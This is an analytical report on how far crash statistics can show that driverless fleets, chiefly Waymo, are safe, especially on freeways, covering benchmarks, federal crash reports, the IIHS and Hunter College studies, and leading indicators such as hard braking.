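Suppose a fleet drives 570 million freeway miles without a fatal crash, then switches to a new release that is ten times as dangerous as human drivers. The fleet would still have a 22% chance of driving the next 30 million miles without a fatal crash. Its record would then be 600 million miles without one, but the first 570 million would provide little evidence about the new release.

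Counting only the current release avoids this problem but leaves too little driving. At 600,000 freeway miles a week, a release in service for six weeks covers 3.6 million miles, too few even for the injury test in Phoenix.

Waymo combines data from all its releases. It argues that splitting the data would weaken the statistics, that recent driving makes up most of the total anyway, and that researchers routinely pool data on automatic braking systems from several manufacturers. Those are good reasons to combine the data when estimating how much harm the fleet has prevented so far, but they don't establish how safe the latest release is. Waymo relies on its safety case for that.

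In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor describes revisiting Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues. They asked how much safe driving adds to the confidence engineers already had from earlier evidence, and found that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

For example, suppose a new release has either a tenth of the human rate of fatal crashes or ten times that rate. If the safety case leaves a 10% chance that the release is the dangerous kind, 10 million freeway miles without a fatal crash reduce that chance only to about 6%. Strengthening the safety case until it leaves a 1% chance lowers the risk far more than those miles do, and the same driving would then reduce it to 0.6%.

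A new city also changes the crash rate, because its roads, weather and drivers are different. Before any driving in Miami, Jang's model predicts that Waymo's crash rate there will be between 0.045 and 11.3 per million miles, a 250-fold range. The middle estimate, 0.68, looks too low, because it is less than a quarter of the rate in any of the four cities. This is apparently because the prediction leaves out the effect of the software version involved in nearly all the crashes.

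Crashes may also come in clusters rather than independently, as Waymo's entries into work zones did. If fatal crashes always came in groups of three, there would be a third as many separate events to observe, and the clean miles required by the rule of three would triple from 600 million to 1.8 billion.

The simple calculation is still worth doing. As *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues, assuming that nothing changes gives the best possible case, so a safety claim that fails even under that assumption is certainly too optimistic.

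### Why a heavy tail makes a clean record less reassuring

A heavy tail of rare events doesn't by itself invalidate the rule of three. If a fleet faces 100,000 kinds of rare event, each occurring independently and at a steady rate, the crashes they cause together still form a Poisson process. Driving 600 million miles without such a crash therefore puts the same upper bound on the total crash rate as it would if there were only one kind of event.

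A fleet's safety record may no longer apply when the fleet enters a new city or gets a new software release. If the fleet's risk came from ten familiar hazards, engineers could check whether each was more common in the new city or whether the new release handled it worse. They can't do this for thousands of hazards that the fleet has never met, so they have much less reason to believe that the old record still applies.

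Some rare events also affect a whole fleet at once. A hypothetical fleet drives 300 million freeway miles a year in one region, where human drivers would have 1.5 fatal crashes over that distance. The fleet never has a fatal crash in ordinary conditions, but once a decade on average, thick smoke covers the freeways and 20 of its cars have fatal crashes. That averages two fatal crashes a year, a third more than human drivers would have. Yet the fleet has an 82% chance of driving 600 million miles over two years without a fatal crash.

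Experience with a hazard like this should be measured in years rather than miles. By the rule of three, it would take 30 years without such a disaster to show with 95% confidence that it happens less than once a decade. Adding cars in the same region wouldn't shorten that time, but driving in several regions with separate weather would.

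## What fleet crash and incident records show and leave out

Waymo has driven far enough on city streets to compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers, and it publishes the comparison on its Safety Impact Data Hub. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the vehicle. Waymo reports far fewer crashes than human drivers would average over the same distance.

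| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | About 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's percentages and the number of crashes it says its cars avoided. The intervals treat the human rate as exact, which is reasonable because it is based on billions of miles of driving. They allow for chance in the number of Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark.

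### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police records in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles. It then makes two adjustments that raise the human injury rate. It corrects for unreported injury crashes, as it does in its freeway benchmarks, and it gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because ride-hailing trips concentrate in dense districts with more crashes. Waymo (2025) reports in its data release notes that this weighting raised the injury benchmark by 29% on data through July 2024.

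Correcting for unreported crashes and weighting for location are both sensible, and the conclusion doesn't depend on them. The reduction in injury crashes is 82% with both adjustments, about 74% without the correction for unreported crashes, and about 66% without either.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police records. In a study of 25 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall, and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

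### Why the result applies only to surface streets

The benchmark leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a separate comparison, and the results include no test of deaths alone. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo describes the comparison as one for surface streets. People still cite the figures in arguments about freeways. For example, the headline of Sataua's article on the November freeway ban mentioned Waymo's lower crash rate.

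Part of the 82% reduction comes from types of crashes that are rare on freeways. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections over the same distance, and Waymo had 15. Without those crashes and the ones involving pedestrians and cyclists, the reduction is 67%. This suggests that 82% would be too optimistic for freeways, even if Waymo's cars handled each type of crash as well there as on other roads. The 67% isn't an estimate for freeways either, because speeds are higher there and the remaining crash types occur in different proportions.

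More than half of the remaining crashes are rear-end collisions, for which Waymo's reduction is only 48%. Rear-end collisions are also the most common type of crash on freeways.

It is unclear how Waymo keeps freeway driving out of its figures. The 2025 release notes, which predate the public freeway launch, describe no step for removing freeway miles or crashes. The downloadable files defined in those notes have no column for road type. Outsiders could pick out most freeway crashes from the locations given, but the files break down mileage only by map cells of about half a square mile. One cell can contain both a freeway and the streets around it.

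Any freeway miles left in the total probably have little effect on the headline reduction. If 10 million of the miles were on freeways and involved no injury crashes, removing them would lower the reduction from 82.1% to 81.4%.

### What a federal crash report covers

Waymo's own crash counts come from reports it files under NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO), which has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. A company must report a crash if the system was engaged within the 30 seconds before it. The order originally covered damage of any amount, but since June 2025, a crash with only property damage generally must be reported if the damage exceeds $1,000, if only one vehicle was involved, or if the automated vehicle struck something.

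The SGO doesn't require companies to report mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. It also doesn't cover near misses or cars that drive into a closed lane and leave without a collision. Waymo's cars entered closures at least 24 times in 2026, and the public record of those events comes mainly from recall filings.

The order covers some crashes in which the automated vehicle touched nothing, if someone alleges that it contributed. That is presumably why there is a federal report on the October 2025 crash on US 101, in which a pickup truck fell from the highway after a collision beside a stopped Waymo car. Waymo's safety comparison leaves this crash out because nothing hit the Waymo, and would also leave it out because it happened on a freeway.

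Waymo has a fair reason for counting only crashes in which another road user or object touched its car. Police records don't list vehicles that nobody hit, so the human benchmark also omits drivers who cause a crash without contact. But if robotaxis stop in bad places more often than people do, they may cause more of these crashes, and the comparison would miss the difference. Waymo says its analysis covers the hazard of its cars stopping unexpectedly. The analysis includes crashes in which another vehicle hits the stopped Waymo, but omits those in which two other vehicles collide while going around it.

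On surface streets, fleet records probably leave out few crashes that happen without contact with the self-driving car. In Understanding AI's review of 78 serious crashes, only two involved no contact with the Waymo. The share of such crashes could be larger on freeways, where drivers have less time to get around a stopped car.

### Freeway crashes since the public launch

Nobody appears to have published a count of driverless freeway crashes since Waymo opened its freeway service in November 2025. Understanding AI's review ends in mid-March 2026, and the only freeway crash it describes is the one on US 101, which happened before the launch. It doesn't sort the other 77 crashes by type of road. Many happened at stop signs, traffic lights or passenger stops, but in 13, another vehicle rear-ended a moving Waymo car, and some of those could have been on freeways.

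Researchers can use unofficial crash trackers to find crashes worth examining, but a reliable count would have to come from NHTSA's files. A researcher would need to remove duplicate reports, keep only the crashes with no human driver in the car, and check where each one happened.

Waymo has probably had few injury crashes on freeways. If it had driven 10 million freeway miles by August 2026 with 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, that would mean between one and five such crashes, depending on the city. With so few, the description of each one would be more informative than the crash rate.

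Older data add very little about high speeds. Only 16 of the 736 crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed happened on roads with a speed limit above 45 mph.

### What Tesla, truck companies and others disclose

According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can tell how often other companies' vehicles crash per mile.

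Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March. Understanding AI found that the company redacts almost all the important information in its federal reports, including the description of what happened. Tesla's announced total of a million unsupervised robotaxi miles by September 2026 is too small to make up for the missing detail, because by Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers would average only about three injury crashes over that distance.

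Zoox and May Mobility, which runs shuttles in several smaller cities, include usable descriptions in their crash reports. Between August and mid-March, Zoox reported five injury crashes and May Mobility two, and some of these vehicles had a safety driver aboard. In one of the May Mobility crashes, the safety driver fell asleep with a hand resting on the steering wheel, which kept the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant. If supervised and driverless operation were combined in one total, this crash would count as a failure of the automated vehicle, although the safety driver caused it.

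Self-driving truck companies also have to report crashes, but none appears to publish a comparison with human drivers, as Waymo does. Aurora's 440,000 driverless miles would be too few for a useful comparison. At the freeway crash rates for passenger vehicles, human drivers would average between 0.3 and 1.1 injury crashes over that distance, so even zero injury crashes would be weak evidence of safety.

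Even less information is available about the Chinese fleets. Baidu's Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove public posts about robotaxi crashes.

### The judgement behind the 68% figure

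The IIHS study independently supports Waymo's claim about surface streets. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records and reduced them to 977 separate incidents. They removed cases that weren't crashes, weren't on public roads or happened while a person was driving, and two with incomplete descriptions, which left 736.

Judging by their descriptions, 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles were at least possibly serious enough to report to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

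The result depends heavily on how serious a crash must be to count.

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every crash in the sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those judged "yes" or "maybe" reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Those judged "yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row unfairly compares tiny scrapes that Waymo had to report with human crashes serious enough to involve the police. The researchers chose the middle row, which is cautious because it includes the doubtful cases. Their judgements also seem consistent, since the federal reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of the crashes they judged unreportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the reportable ones.

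The 68% average hides large differences between crash types. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were themselves rear-ended only 40% less often. The interval for the second figure runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, so it is compatible with no improvement. The second result is more worrying for freeways, where a car approaching from behind may be doing 70 mph.

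### Comparing crash types without mileage

Comparing the mix of crash types doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every operator. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reduced 3,773 federal filings to 2,450 incidents. An AI model sorted their descriptions into standard crash types, and Jang compared the 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human crashes.

Under every definition Jang tried, crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share. In the more serious rear-end crashes, another vehicle hit the driverless vehicle from behind about eight times as often as the driverless vehicle hit the one in front. Among human drivers, the two are equally common.

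These results describe the mix of crash types, not the number of crashes. A fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. The finding about turning also has little bearing on freeways, where cars don't turn across oncoming traffic.

The pitfalls Jang documents may be more useful to people working with the federal data than the main findings. Operators often tow their own cars after minor damage, so towing is a poor sign of a serious crash. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. Crashes also look milder when the car is empty. About 28% of driverless crashes above Jang's severity threshold injured someone, compared with 66% of human ones, but the driverless figure rises to 44% when a passenger was aboard.

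The operators' descriptions can mislead too. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the AI model classified only seven of them that way from the text. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result. Human readers may make fewer such errors than the model, but the IIHS researchers also relied on operators' descriptions.

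### The Hunter College dispute

In July 2026 a research programme at New York's Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans published a report that appeared to contradict Waymo's results. It compared Waymo's national record with the record of New York City's for-hire vehicles, which include Ubers and taxis. According to Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, Waymo had about 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than those vehicles, but one and a half times their rate of crashes with a death or serious injury.

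Nessen (2026) reported in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* that the second figure came from three Waymo crashes and 16 for-hire crashes. With so few crashes, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.3 to 5. Even if every number had been right, Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from less than a third of the for-hire rate to five times as high.

Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, looked into one of the three Waymo crashes. An empty Waymo was waiting in a queue at a red light in San Francisco when a Tesla doing 98 mph hit the queue, killing a person in another car, which then bumped the Waymo. Waymo's own comparison also includes such crashes, because it counts every crash regardless of fault. The example therefore doesn't justify dropping the crash from only one side of the comparison, but it shows how little can be learned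 about Waymo's driving from three crashes.

The researchers later retracted the safety comparison, citing discrepancies in the city's data on for-hire crashes and in how the city defines them. Their revised report found that Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes and 87% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the for-hire vehicles (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). If the Waymo figures in the calculation did not change, the corrected number of serious for-hire crashes must be about 185 instead of 16.

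The researchers still had good reason to ask for a comparison with professional drivers, whom robotaxis would replace. Waymo says such a comparison could be informative but that no public data support one across a wide range of crash outcomes. The revised result doesn't establish how Waymo would perform in New York, where it has not carried passengers, and it doesn't measure freeway safety.

### Hard braking and other early signs

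Measuring safety without waiting for crashes requires an event that occurs often and is related to harm. Hard braking is a natural candidate. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking by cars connected to Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. On freeways, drivers braked hard about once every 330 miles, roughly 600 times as often as crashes occurred on California's freeways.

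Stretches of road with more hard braking also had more crashes, after allowing for road type, ramps and the number of lanes. At a merge between two busy freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, drivers braked hard at more than 70 times the average rate for California freeways, and more than 80 crashes had occurred there in ten years.

Hard braking was much more strongly related to crashes in Virginia than in California. If the model uses a natural logarithm, ten times as much hard braking went with about 70% more crashes in Virginia but only about 5% more in California.

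The study used hard braking to identify dangerous roads in ordinary traffic, so it doesn't establish that hard braking also identifies dangerous driverless fleets. A robotaxi may brake hard because it noticed a hazard late, because another driver cut in, or because it mistook a shadow for an obstacle. If it fails to brake when it should, and drives smoothly into a coned-off lane, a count of hard braking won't include the error.

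The number of closures a fleet enters, divided by the number it passes, measures that failure directly. This rate would also show much sooner than crash counts whether a fix had worked. If entries were independent and continued at the autumn rate of 11 in 40 days, there would be a 5% chance of going 11 days without one. But several cars can enter the same closure, so entries may not be independent, and a convincing test would need to last longer, perhaps a month or two. The fleet would also have to keep passing as many closures as before.

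Another useful measure is the time a fleet's cars spend stopped in freeway lanes. With the invented traffic and crash risk used earlier for a stopped car, there would be one crash on average for every 400 minutes stopped. An operator could track this time every week and reduce it before a crash happened.

Operators could make any of these measures look better without making their cars safer. For example, a company could leave out of its count any closure its software failed to recognise, so outsiders would need to check the count against highway agencies' records.

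### What operators would need to publish

To judge freeway safety, outsiders would need five kinds of data that operators either don't publish now or publish only in part.

| Data | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Driverless freeway miles by month, region and software release | How often the fleet crashes on freeways, and whether the rate changes after an update |
| Full descriptions of freeway crashes, including those in which nothing touched the car | Whether the fleet causes crashes that the present comparison leaves out |
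| Freeway closures passed and entered | Whether a fix for closed lanes worked |
| Stops in freeway lanes, with their length and cause | How much danger the fallback stops create |
| Hard braking, with its cause and the distance to the car behind | Whether the cars notice hazards late or brake for things that aren't there |

Regulators could require the first two through the existing crash-reporting system. Teoh and colleagues recommend standard mileage reports by month and location that separate driverless from supervised driving. They also want NHTSA to use the same injury scale as police reports and to forbid companies from blacking out a whole description.

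The other three would need new definitions, such as what counts as entering a closure. Some details could reveal trade secrets, but monthly totals would reveal very little. Waymo already publishes its mileage for thousands of small areas, so separating freeways from surface streets should be a fairly small addition.
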